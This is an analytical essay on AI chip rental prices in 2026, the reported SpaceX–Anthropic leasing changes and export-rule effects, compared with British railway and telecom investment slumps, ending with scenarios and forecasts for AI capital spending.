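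By late October, Ornn's rental prices had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Andreessen Horowitz calculations reported by Asianet Newsable. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives the rises as 143%, 111% and 54%, from the same data. But 143% is also the top of the range that Andreessen Horowitz gave when comparing prices with the rents that steady depreciation would imply, so the article probably mixes up the two comparisons.

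Silicon Data's on-demand prices rose for every chip it tracked, but its B200 price rose far less than Ornn's. Its H100 price went from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, while its B200 price went only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Silicon Data's January price for the B200 was already more than twice the price Ornn recorded in early March. A difference between asking and paid prices could explain part of that gap, but it can't easily explain why Ornn's B200 index more than doubled during the year while Silicon Data's had risen by less than a fifth by August.

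Some customers paid more to secure chips for later than they would have paid for chips now. Customers who commit for longer normally get a discount, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rentals, because some companies were very worried about future supply.

People in the industry disagree about whether demand or supply caused the rise. SemiAnalysis stresses demand, especially from AI agents and from image and video generators. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia gave the same explanation in April and also listed shortages of power, memory and chipmaking capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

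Michael Burry argues that old chips earned more mainly because memory and power were scarce, and that their rents will drop once those shortages ease and Nvidia's Rubin generation arrives, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He has bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stands to gain if rents drop. Chamath Palihapitiya of the investment firm Social Capital also blames a lack of electricity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall'*.

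Supply was limited partly by memory, whose contract prices for two common types were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier by SemiAnalysis's estimate, which pushed up server prices. But capacity still grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count. A supply shock is the closest match among the three, but it is only part of the explanation, because demand also grew unusually fast and shortages kept suppliers from catching up. Neither the shortages nor the growth in demand explains why the H200's rent rose more than four times as much as the H100's on Ornn's index. The H200's larger memory suits agents better, but nobody has shown that this accounts for so large a difference.

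### The slip of October and November

Ornn's prices for three chips peaked within about a month of each other. SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026) gives the late November prices and how far each had fallen from its peak. The table's peak prices are calculated from these figures.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak price | Price in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
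| B300 | Mid-October | About $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | November 8 | About $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | November 11 | About $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |

Even after the fall, the B200 cost 48% more than in late August. Liquid Compute's index for the B300 shows lower prices and milder changes. It rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell 7% to $7.19 by November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

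Contract prices fell too. On December 4, SemiAnalysis wrote that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall it had seen for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. (The GB300 pairs the same generation of GPU with Nvidia's own processors in large linked systems.) SemiAnalysis draws on many buyers and sellers, so its figure is better evidence than the larger falls that individuals have described. One executive at a company that runs AI models for customers told The Information that prices on some multi-year leases had dropped 30–40% within weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI had just agreed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below the October average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

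The most discussed price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out part of the data centers it uses for Elon Musk's Grok models. SemiAnalysis told clients on November 25 that SpaceX had lowered its rate for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. That brought small customers close to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google were already paying, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Before the cut, small customers had paid up to 50% more than bulk customers for the same chip.

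SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering the chips to others from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed the report. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) puts Anthropic's departure after the middle of 2027. If that is right, SpaceX could deliver the chips in early 2027 only if one of the two companies ended the lease sooner. The contract described in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) lets either company leave with 90 days' notice.

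At $5 an hour the cluster would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month from December. Losing that income would not by itself hurt SpaceX much, but SpaceX would lose much more if Anthropic left altogether. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts the SpaceX agreement would not run past the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts.

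### China and Southeast Asia

American export rules have split the market, and rents inside and outside China moved in opposite directions in November. A November 16 rule closed the loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. One reseller said B300 rents inside China then rose nearly 10% in about two weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. A smuggled server with eight B300s cost about $3 million in China, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million for one in the United States. Another reseller had no B300 servers to sell or rent and offered older chips instead.

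Rents in China were already firm before the rule. In mid-September the highest monthly rent for an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan, and a buyer and a seller of H200 servers were close to a deal at 134,000, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. By October 9 a supplier in the northwest was asking 132,000 yuan a month for H200 servers on a five-year lease, the highest five-year price so far, according to the same publisher's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. That is 22.92 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $3.40. Ornn's $6.53 is for a short rental rather than a five-year lease on a whole machine, so the difference doesn't show that computing is cheaper in China.

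Chinese suppliers were not giving discounts for larger orders or longer contracts either. In September, one asked 128,000 yuan a month per server for 256 H200 servers on five-year terms, while another, in a different region, asked 123,000 yuan per server for 32 servers, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indices trade flat across the board*. These are asking prices, and Shanghai Metals Market warned of problems delivering H200s in the region where the 256 servers were offered.

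Data centers in Southeast Asia face the opposite problem, because Chinese technology groups were their biggest customers. Nvidia has also set a limit of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Its cloud partners in every country may sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese companies. One Singapore group said it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds were trying to pass their spare capacity on to American customers through brokers. Freedom Bunker quotes a Goldman Sachs specialist, Sean Johnstone, who saw an unusual number of used B300 systems come up for sale after the rule and called the glut temporary.

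The rule was therefore a supply shock for customers in China and a demand shock for data centers in Malaysia or Thailand. It probably also pushed American rents down in late November, but it cannot have started the decline, because all three of Ornn's peaks came before November 16.

### Three readings of the slip

The chip shortage may be ending. SpaceX资讯 argues that the premium small customers paid because they could not find chips has mostly disappeared. Some AI companies are also reselling compute they no longer need, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*.

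Spending data give this reading some support. Ramp, which handles payments for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that their spending on AI tokens jumped 42% in July, then grew by only 1.5% in August and September together and 1.65% in October. The largest 1% of customers, who account for about 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed their spending first. Spending recovered in the week to November 15, when it was 12% higher than a month earlier. Meanwhile, Ornn put the price of Anthropic's tokens at $0.75 per million, down from $1.46 in late August. A lab that rented B200s at the hourly rate was paying 48% more per chip to produce tokens that sold for about half as much each, which makes sense only if each chip was producing far more tokens than before.

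The analysis firm New Street Research does not see SpaceX's price cut as a collapse, CafeF reports. It thinks SpaceX just gave small customers roughly the price that large ones already had. That description is accurate, but it is not much of an alternative to the first reading, because a seller who can charge small customers 50% more has no reason to stop unless they can rent elsewhere. It also doesn't explain why contracts of three to five years became cheaper.

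Musk agrees that prices are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little, but he says SpaceX is seeing prices rise significantly for large blocks with good networking. This could be true, since few suppliers can offer such blocks and the indexes draw mostly on neoclouds and smaller deals. However, Musk sells such blocks and gave no figures. SpaceX's offer of 50,000 H200s at less than the going rate suggests otherwise, although those are older chips for later delivery. Musk also said that SpaceX "desperately" wanted to rent GB300s for Grok, provided they were already running.

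SemiAnalysis does not think the industry has peaked. It assumes rents of about $12 an hour for the GB300 when it models new projects, and SpaceX's lower prices are still roughly within that range. On December 3 TechCrunch reported that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all saw fairly stable rents, which World Journal interprets as a sign that compute is poorly distributed rather than in surplus. SemiAnalysis reported the 10% fall on December 4.

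The B300, the newest of the three chips, peaked first and fell furthest on Ornn's index. If new chips were making old ones obsolete, the oldest should have dropped first. The H100 and H200 rose in the week to November 28 while the B300 fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which uses an index it does not name. That pattern fits a wave of new Blackwell capacity reaching customers whose spending had slowed since July. Of the three shocks, a mild demand shock comes closest to explaining it, with the export rule adding to the effect from mid-November. Tight credit may also have contributed, since a neocloud that needs cash to pay its lenders will accept a lower rent to fill its machines quickly.

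The evidence covers less than two months, and nobody outside the two companies knows why Anthropic might give up the H200s. It could be moving the same work to newer chips, which would be weak evidence about demand, or it could need less compute than it had planned.

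## How long earlier investment slumps lasted, and why

AI has not yet had an investment slump to study, since companies were still spending more on chips each month when chip rental prices began to slip. British railways in the nineteenth century and telecommunications around 2000 give some idea of how long one might last. Investors in both industries also paid for networks far ahead of demand, and yearly spending later fell by more than half. One of the three slumps in these industries ended within six years. After the other two, spending was still below its peak more than two decades later, although use of the networks kept growing.

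| Boom | Peak spending in a year | Lowest year afterwards | Peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | £11.0 million (1839) | £4.8 million (1843) | 1845 |
| British railways, 1840s | £43.9 million (1847) | £9.0 million (1856) | Not by 1870 |
| British railways, 1860s | About £30 million (1865) | About £7.5 million (1869) | Record ends in 1870 |
| US telecommunications | $118.1 billion (2000) | $57.0 billion (2003) | Not by 2025 |
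| Undersea cables | $13.0 billion (2001) | $1.2 billion (2003) | Record ends in 2003 |

The railway figures come from two papers by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024). The telecommunications series comes from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) by USTelecom, an industry group, and the 2025 figure of $92.6 billion is from its *Broadband Infrastructure* page. The cable figures are estimates by the research firm TeleGeography, published by Light Reading. They count a cable's whole cost in the year it entered service, so the builders' spending rose and fell more gradually than the figures show. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

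The British railway boom of the 1840s was much bigger relative to the economy than the AI boom. Railway investment was 7.3% of British GDP in 1847, while AI capex was a little under 2% of American GDP in 2026. But AI spending has grown faster than telecoms spending did. According to a chart by the investment firm Vanguard, it rose by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in under four years, while telecoms spending took between five and six years to rise by about 1.2 points.

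### Three railway booms

British railway companies raised nearly all their money from individuals. Parliament had to approve each line, because the companies needed the power to make landowners sell. The share-buying boom of the 1830s ended in panics in 1836 and 1837, but companies kept building the lines they had started, and spending did not peak until 1839. It then stayed at or below 60% of that peak for four years, and exceeded the peak in 1845. By the definitions used earlier, this downturn was neither temporary nor lasting. The lines did well, and Odlyzko estimates that their investors earned more than the market return.

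The next boom was far larger. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of line in 1846, more than the whole network then in service, but only 8 miles in 1850. Spending again lagged behind speculation, which was wildest in the autumn of 1845. Spending peaked in 1847 and was still £24.8 million in 1849, when railway shares were near their lowest. According to Odlyzko, shareholders had already put so much into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for nothing. From 1851 to 1860, spending was between £9 million and £13 million a year. Even in the third boom, 18 years after the 1847 peak, spending was about a third below that peak.

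Customers kept using the railways, and revenue rose from £8.4 million in 1847 to £15.0 million in 1852, but the network nearly doubled in length over the same period. The nearest railway equivalent to the rent on a chip is revenue per mile, which depends on both fares and traffic. It fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10%, but in 1850 ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83%, well under the 3–3.5% on government bonds. The railway companies survived and kept the lines, so the losses fell on their shareholders.

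By the 1860s the British public wanted more railways, but hardly anyone would buy ordinary railway shares, so contractors financed the lines they built. Lord Redesdale, Parliament's leading opponent of the practice, estimated that they charged 30–40% more than the work would have cost a company that raised its own money. Official figures missed much of the financing, so even experts underestimated how much was being built. The boom continued even when interest rates rose to painful levels. In May 1866 Overend, Gurney, one of London's biggest finance houses, failed. The following year even prominent railways could not renew their loans, the government refused to help, and a few went bankrupt. By 1869 railway spending was about a quarter of its peak, though the network had grown by about half over the decade.

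### Telecommunications after 2000

American telecom capex more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. It then fell 6% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and 21% in 2003, which took it back to roughly its 1996 level. It has never regained its 2000 peak, and the gap would be wider after adjusting for inflation. But 2000 was a spike, so the 1996–2001 average is a fairer benchmark. That average was $85.6 billion, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025), and annual spending did not exceed it again until 2021.

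Builders had misjudged demand badly. In September 2000 an executive at the internet carrier UUNET said that use had doubled every three months for five years, which is sixteenfold growth every year. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, found that internet traffic was really doubling about once a year, and that at the end of 1997 it took up only 10% of the bandwidth on long-distance networks. Private data lines, with 45%, were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls, with the other 45%, by 10%. At those rates total demand after four years comes to:

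0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

Odlyzko's estimate of actual traffic growth over the four years is also about fourfold. The capacity of long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as many miles of fibre and new equipment let each fibre carry about a hundred times as much. If supply and demand were in balance at the start, capacity was about 125 times too large at the end. Even if all traffic had doubled every year after that, it would have taken seven years to catch up.

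The price of capacity between major American and European cities fell by about 70% a year for three years, according to Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End*. A line from New York to Los Angeles that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 cost less than $150,000 in early 2002, a fall of over 90%. By comparison, the composite rent for an H100 fell by 57% over a similar period to October 2025. But bandwidth prices levelled off long before investment recovered. From April 2002 rents on the New York–London route rose slightly every month, partly because some of the most aggressive carriers were competing on fewer routes, according to Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising*. American telecom companies were still cutting their spending a year later. So if chip rents stabilise in 2027, that alone will not show that investment is about to recover.

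The surplus was worst under the Atlantic. Six new cables entered service between 2000 and 2003 and bankrupted some of the companies that had built them, according to Computerwoche's *Trans-Atlantic Internet cables may be filled by 2014*. On land, carriers defaulted on the loans that had paid for their networks, and by 2003 North American demand for new fibre was 72% below its peak, according to Lightwave's *More consolidation is required to balance supply and demand*. The fall in demand hurt fibre makers, who had expanded their factories just as the boom ended.

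Telecom companies also had a different reason for spending than other technology buyers. *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, by Jonathan McCarthy, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces the surge of 2000 to excessive hopes of profit in the communications industries. Spending on computers and software was already slowing that year, according to the paper. *IT Investment* (Doms 2005) attributes part of the 2001 recession to the contraction in technology spending. A deep cut in AI capex could likewise contribute to a recession, which could weaken the demand that was supposed to pay for the investment.

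### Use, debt and durability

Growing use did not prevent a long slump. Railway revenue rose by 79% in the five years after 1847, and traffic on American internet backbones doubled every year through the crash. Investors cared more about how much of the capacity customers were using and what it earned. When railway spending recovered in 1845, revenue per mile had risen 13% in two years, and profitable lines were already open. After 1847, revenue per mile took eight years to recover from its low, and ordinary shares were still paying poorly in 1858. So the fast growth of Anthropic's revenue, for example, does not guarantee a short slump. Revenue would have to grow faster than the capacity added by the chips already on order.

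Debt explains the length of these slumps less well than one might expect. The railways carried little debt during their boom, yet the slump that followed was one of the longest on record. In 1850 ordinary shareholders had supplied 62% of the railways' capital and bondholders less than a quarter. Bonds and preference shares, whose owners are paid before ordinary shareholders, went on yielding about 5% with essentially no defaults. Heavy borrowing did not clearly make spending fall faster either. Two years after their peaks, railway spending was down 44% and the far more indebted telecom companies' spending was down 39%. Defaults eliminated much of the telecom debt early in the slump, yet spending stayed near $70 billion a year for most of the following decade.

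Debt did affect who took the losses and who kept the assets. Railway companies survived because shareholders had no right to their money back, while many telecom companies lost their networks to creditors and new owners. But bad returns may have prolonged slumps more than debt did, because investors remembered them. People who had lost money on ordinary railway shares in the 1840s were still avoiding them in the 1860s, so contractors had to raise money elsewhere. If that is right, an AI slump that disappointed shareholders enough could last a long time even if few borrowers defaulted.

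The third explanation is that the surplus lasts as long as the assets do. Track and fibre work for decades, so a surplus of either lasts until demand catches up. All five booms in the table left durable assets, so they fit this explanation but can't show whether a surplus of short-lived assets ends sooner. The nearest comparison with short-lived equipment is the pause in cloud building in 2023. Amazon's and Meta's annual accounts show that both companies cut capex that year and spent more in 2024 than they had before the cut. The need to replace ageing servers may have contributed to the recovery, but the cut was small, and the rush to buy AI chips after the success of ChatGPT explains the recovery at least as well.

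### Did cheap fibre feed the internet?

In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a Takshashila Institution discussion paper, Goswami (2026) calls the AI boom a "productive bubble", arguing that infrastructure usually outlasts the companies that pay for it. American telecom companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre, and 85–95% of it was unused at the peak. WorldCom, Global Crossing and others went bankrupt, but the fibre stayed in the ground. By 2003 bandwidth was cheap enough to make new kinds of business possible, and within about a decade demand had absorbed the surplus. Goswami expects the AI buildout to leave something similar behind.

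The fibre remained useful, and people paid less to use it than they would have if its builders had recovered their costs. But the share left dark, or unused, exaggerates the waste. Most of the cost of laying a land cable is digging the trench, so a company that is already digging has good reason to lay many spare strands.

It is harder to show that cheap fibre caused the internet's growth. Odlyzko estimates that traffic on American backbones doubled every year from 1997 to 2002, growing no faster after prices had collapsed than when capacity was expensive. Long-distance transport was also a small part of the cost of internet service. In 2002, carrying all American backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year at market prices, while businesses and institutions were paying about $15 billion a year for internet connections. A home broadband user needed about $3 of backbone capacity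 a month. Most of the money went on local wires, equipment and service at the edges of the network.

The $3 a month was partly a result of the glut. Two years earlier, capacity on the New York–Los Angeles line had cost twelve times as much. If backbone capacity had still been that expensive, the same user would have needed $36 of it a month, and many households would probably have gone without. Cheap fibre therefore seems to have been necessary for what followed, but far from sufficient. American telecom companies spent another $520 billion between 2003 and 2010, much of it on home broadband and mobile networks. Odlyzko also warned in 2002 that new technologies still took about a decade to spread widely. The fibre could stay usable for that long.

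### Why a surplus of chips would clear sooner and leave less

A simple calculation shows how much the life of the equipment matters. Suppose capacity is S times what customers want at a price that covers its cost, demand grows by a share g each year, a share d of the equipment retires each year, and nobody buys more. The surplus is gone after t years, when S × (1 − d)ᵗ = (1 + g)ᵗ. Solving for t gives:

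t = ln S / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 − d))

With a 50% surplus, S is 1.5. Chips retire at 15% a year, as in the earlier examples, and fibre at close to zero.

| Growth in demand a year | Years to clear a fibre surplus | Years to clear a chip surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 65% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The short life of chips makes a big difference only when demand is weak. If demand keeps growing by 65% a year, the surplus clears in less than a year whether chips have short or long lives. Real surpluses would take longer to clear than the table suggests, because chips that companies have already ordered would keep arriving.

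A glut on the scale of 2001, with 125 times too much capacity, is also very unlikely in AI because installed chips can't be upgraded the way fibre was. Most of the growth in fibre capacity came from new equipment at the ends of the cable, which multiplied what the existing strands could carry. Better software can get more work out of an installed chip, but a hundredfold gain in four years on the same chip and the same task would be extraordinary.

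For the same reasons, a bust would leave less behind. If 15% of the chips were retired each year, 44% would still be working after five years and 20% after ten, and newer designs would do the same work with less electricity. Cheap leftover chips could therefore support a next wave only if it came within a few years. If the uses that could fill the surplus take a decade to spread, as Odlyzko expected of internet services, most of those chips will be gone by then. It would help that nearly all working AI chips already have customers, unlike most of the fibre of 2000. Goswami reports that a shortage of supply still limited how much AI models could be run in mid-2026, and that the overbuilding is in capacity planned for future agents and in corporate chips that often sit idle more than half the time.

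Buildings and power connections are the AI boom's closest equivalent to fibre, because they could serve several generations of chips. They make up about a third of the cost of the campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. If the 2026 spending splits the same way, about $300 billion of the trillion is going into them. The power connections may be the most valuable to a later owner, since a new power project in the United States typically takes about five years to connect to the grid. The buildings may need expensive changes before a later owner can use them. Nvidia's Rubin chip draws roughly three times as much power as an H100, so halls designed for older chips may lack the cooling and wiring for newer ones.

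### How far five cases can support a forecast

The table's five rows provide much less evidence than five independent cases would. Three rows describe one industry in one country, and American telecoms and undersea cables were parts of the same boom. The cases are also biased towards disasters. Odlyzko notes that historians seldom mention the railway boom of the 1830s, which ended well for investors. Mild pauses such as the one in 2023 get even less attention. A complete list of investment slumps would probably include many more short ones.

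Measuring a slump from the peak can also mislead when spending has just jumped. According to TrendForce, AI capex more than doubled in 2026, so returning to the 2025 level would mean a fall of about half, as deep as the telecom slump. Companies would still buy more computing power each year than they did in 2024, and such a fall would be a poor reason to expect 25 years of weak spending.

The largest AI spenders are also richer than the telecom companies were. Goswami compares the independent labs, which depend on outside money, with the telecom operators that borrowed heavily and failed, but treats Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as profitable companies that risk only a bad investment. Their profits make bankruptcy unlikely, but are weaker evidence about how long a slump would last. The British railways of the 1840s were also solvent, but their owners spent less for two decades because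 the returns were poor.

These cases can't be used to estimate how likely an AI slump is to be short or lasting, but they are useful for testing confident claims. Rising use did not bring a quick recovery after 1847 or 2000, which is evidence against the claim that it would guarantee one for AI. Any forecast that AI will repeat the telecom slump also has to account for chips wearing out within years.

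People in earlier booms also had precedents, which misled them. During the telecom slump, the consultancy TeleChoice calculated that customers could use up all the spare fibre as early as 2003 or 2004, according to eWeek, but American carriers spent less in 2003 than in any other year of the slump. Railway investors in the 1840s had a more persuasive precedent, since the boom of the 1830s had looked like a mistake until the lines opened and made money. Odlyzko argues that this experience led them to dismiss warnings about the next boom.

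## Three paths for AI spending and the capacity each would leave

Forecasters in late 2026 mostly expected AI spending to grow strongly in 2027 and then to slow, level off or dip in 2028. None of those described below predicted a five-year slump, though several explained what could cause one. A temporary downturn, a plateau and a lasting downturn would all leave more compute than there was at the start, but they would differ in which companies fail and who ends up owning the machines.

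### Capacity after three years

Suppose companies start with 100 units of working capacity, retire 15% of it each year, and were buying 80 units a year when spending stopped growing. Eighty is realistic because, if capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, as Epoch AI estimates, about 67 of every 100 units now in place arrived in that year.

| Path | Units bought each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Yearly demand growth that keeps rents level |
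|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary downturn | 56, 80, 100 | 141 | 200 | 270 | 39% |
| Plateau | 80, 80, 80 | 165 | 220 | 267 | 39% |
| Lasting downturn | 32, 32, 32 | 117 | 131 | 144 | 13% |

Capacity grows on every path, because even after a 60% cut companies buy 32 units a year and retire only 15 to 20. Rents therefore fall only if demand grows more slowly than capacity. If the elasticity is 1 and demand grows by 10% a year, rents halve over three years on the first two paths and fall 7% on the third. If demand instead grows by 40% a year, rents end the three years within 3% of where they started on the first two paths and 91% higher on the third.

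That last result could not persist by itself, because with rents up 91%, anyone who could raise money and find power would build. So a downturn would last only if customer demand grew by less than about 13% a year, which would leave rents low, or if an obstacle such as closed debt markets or a construction ban prevented building, which would leave rents high.

The temporary downturn and the plateau would leave almost the same capacity. If demand grows by 40% a year, rents would barely move during the temporary downturn, but on the plateau they would drop 15% in the first year, because capacity would still be growing by 65%. They would recover by the third year.

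These figures assume that a dollar buys the same amount of computing each year. If it buys 30% more every year, a budget that stays at 40% of its peak pays for about 42, 54 and 70 units in successive years, and capacity reaches 208 after three years instead of 144. Higher memory and chip prices would have the opposite effect.

### A temporary downturn

A temporary downturn could start if lenders refuse to fund neoclouds, if power connections run late, or if a bad quarter at a large lab leads hyperscalers to postpone orders. Trouble among the neoclouds alone would not be enough to cause one. UBS estimates that they account for 8% of AI capex and that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Even if every neocloud stopped buying, total spending would fall 30% only if the five large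 companies cut theirs by more than a quarter. UBS therefore expects delayed projects and mergers rather than a collapse.

The downturn ends when companies place the orders they postponed, and hyperscalers that still have more customers than chips have good reason to do so. In the meantime, neoclouds whose loans come due while debt markets are closed would fail, as would developers with land but no tenant. Hyperscalers and the stronger neoclouds would be the natural buyers of the failed firms' contracts, chips and power connections, and lenders would take over some of the chips.

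The effect on rents depends on what caused the cut in purchases. Under the price rule, if purchases fall 30%, rents rise 17% if only lenders retreat and fall 15% if demand growth drops to 20%. Grace Peters of J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects something like the first case. If speculative projects for 2028 and 2029 slip, Peters argues in Spear's *J.P. Morgan*, there will be "more of a scarcity premium on the stuff that's already locked in."

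### A plateau

Spending would level off if the big companies reached the limit of what their own profits and the bond market can pay for, as JPMorgan's credit strategists expect. They forecast that AI capex will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then flatten, with companies planning almost no quarterly increase around the turn of 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). They also expect 151 gigawatts of new data centers between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. Debt markets are close to their limit at that scale, so $2.9 trillion would have to come from equity, mostly the hyperscalers' own cash.

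Electricity could impose the same limit. Eric Robertsen of Standard Chartered argued in July that grids cannot supply enough power, so capex growth would have to slow "whether there's money available for it or not" (The Business Times, *AI-driven growth may run out of steam*, 2026).

When spending plateaus, the need to replace retired chips helps sustain it. In the example, 15 of the 80 units bought in the first year replace retired chips, rising to 40 by the fourth year. If capacity reached 533 units, all 80 would be replacements. But owners must still earn enough to want to replace their chips.

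Hyperscalers would probably welcome a plateau in spending, and their suppliers would suffer. Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management called a halt in capex growth a relief for hyperscalers and a negative signal for chipmakers, as Masoni reported in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (2026). Bossard had already sold chip shares and bought Amazon shares. Few data centers would come up for sale at distressed prices, except those of neoclouds that had borrowed expecting rents to rise.

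### A lasting downturn

In Dünya's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı tersine dönebilir*, Jennifer McKeown, chief global economist at the research firm Capital Economics, distinguishes three causes of a profit slump to identify which would do lasting damage. If competition forces AI prices down, the gains move from AI companies to the businesses that use their products, such as banks and hospitals. If electricity and materials become more expensive, energy and metal exporters gain what AI companies lose. Only weak demand for AI hurts the whole chain, and it does the most harm if people permanently lower their expectations of what AI can do for the economy.

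Once demand disappoints, the contracts between companies would spread the damage from one to another. The investor Steve Eisman estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised about $2 trillion for compute, and if they struggle to pay, cloud companies could delay chip orders and data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, expects write-offs and distress at debt-dependent companies in the worst case, and warns that share prices would fall before accountants recorded the losses, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Trump Will ‘Pull Out All The Stops’ For AI*.

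Independent labs whose commitments exceed their revenue could fail along with the neoclouds. The hyperscalers would survive with large write-offs and be among the few buyers with cash, but they would have spare capacity of their own, so used equipment would sell at low prices. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which the surviving American companies raise prices and turn to defence contracts, while Chinese companies with cheap open models take customers in poorer countries.

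The 60% cut in the table takes effect at once, which is unlikely because, according to JPMorgan, much of the 2027 buildout is already paid for. If companies still receive 80 units in the first year and only then drop to 32, capacity reaches 165, 172 and 178 units in successive years. With demand growing by just 5% a year, rents fall 36% in the first year and stay there. A chip that needs $2.24 an hour to break even would earn about $1.43. That is still four times the cost of running it, so owners would keep it on and the surplus would last.

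### Forecasts and their revisions

Forecasts of spending in 2027 rose between July and November. In July, JPMorgan analysts cited consensus forecasts in warning that growth in the five big hyperscalers' capex would drop from 100% in 2026 to 22% in 2027, then to 7%, 2% and 1%. 莊 gives the consensus for 2027 as $925 billion in *摩根大通示警AI灰犀牛！2027年算力支出恐「斷崖式放緩」*. By November, analysts expected $1.04 trillion from only four of the five companies.

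UBS's forecasts have moved the same way. Masoni reported in July that UBS expected hyperscalers' capex to rise 76% to $673 billion in 2026, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. On November 2 the bank forecast total AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 (up 40%) and $1.5 trillion in 2028 (up 7%). The later forecast covers more companies, so only part of the difference comes from a change in UBS's outlook. *UBS trims HK 2027 GDP growth outlook to 3.5pc* (Feng, 2026) reports that UBS's research arm in Hong Kong forecast a 70% jump for 2027 on November 26.

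China National Radio's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by 12% in 2028, and that Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics forecasts a 10% fall in AI investment that year. But CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* presents the 10% fall as a scenario Redwood worked through. Capital Economics had guessed in September that the AI bubble would start to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* (2026).

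| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | What the forecast covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July | Hyperscalers | +25% | +6% |
| UBS | November 2 | All AI capex | +40% | +7% |
| JPMorgan | November | All AI capex | Nearly double | About flat |
| Goldman Sachs | November | Hyperscalers' AI capex | +50% | No figure |
| Entext | November | AI capex | About +25% | No figure |
| Morgan Stanley | By November 27 | Cloud companies | No figure | +12% |
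| Capital Economics | November | Hyperscalers for 2027, AI investment for 2028 | About +25% | Possibly −10% |

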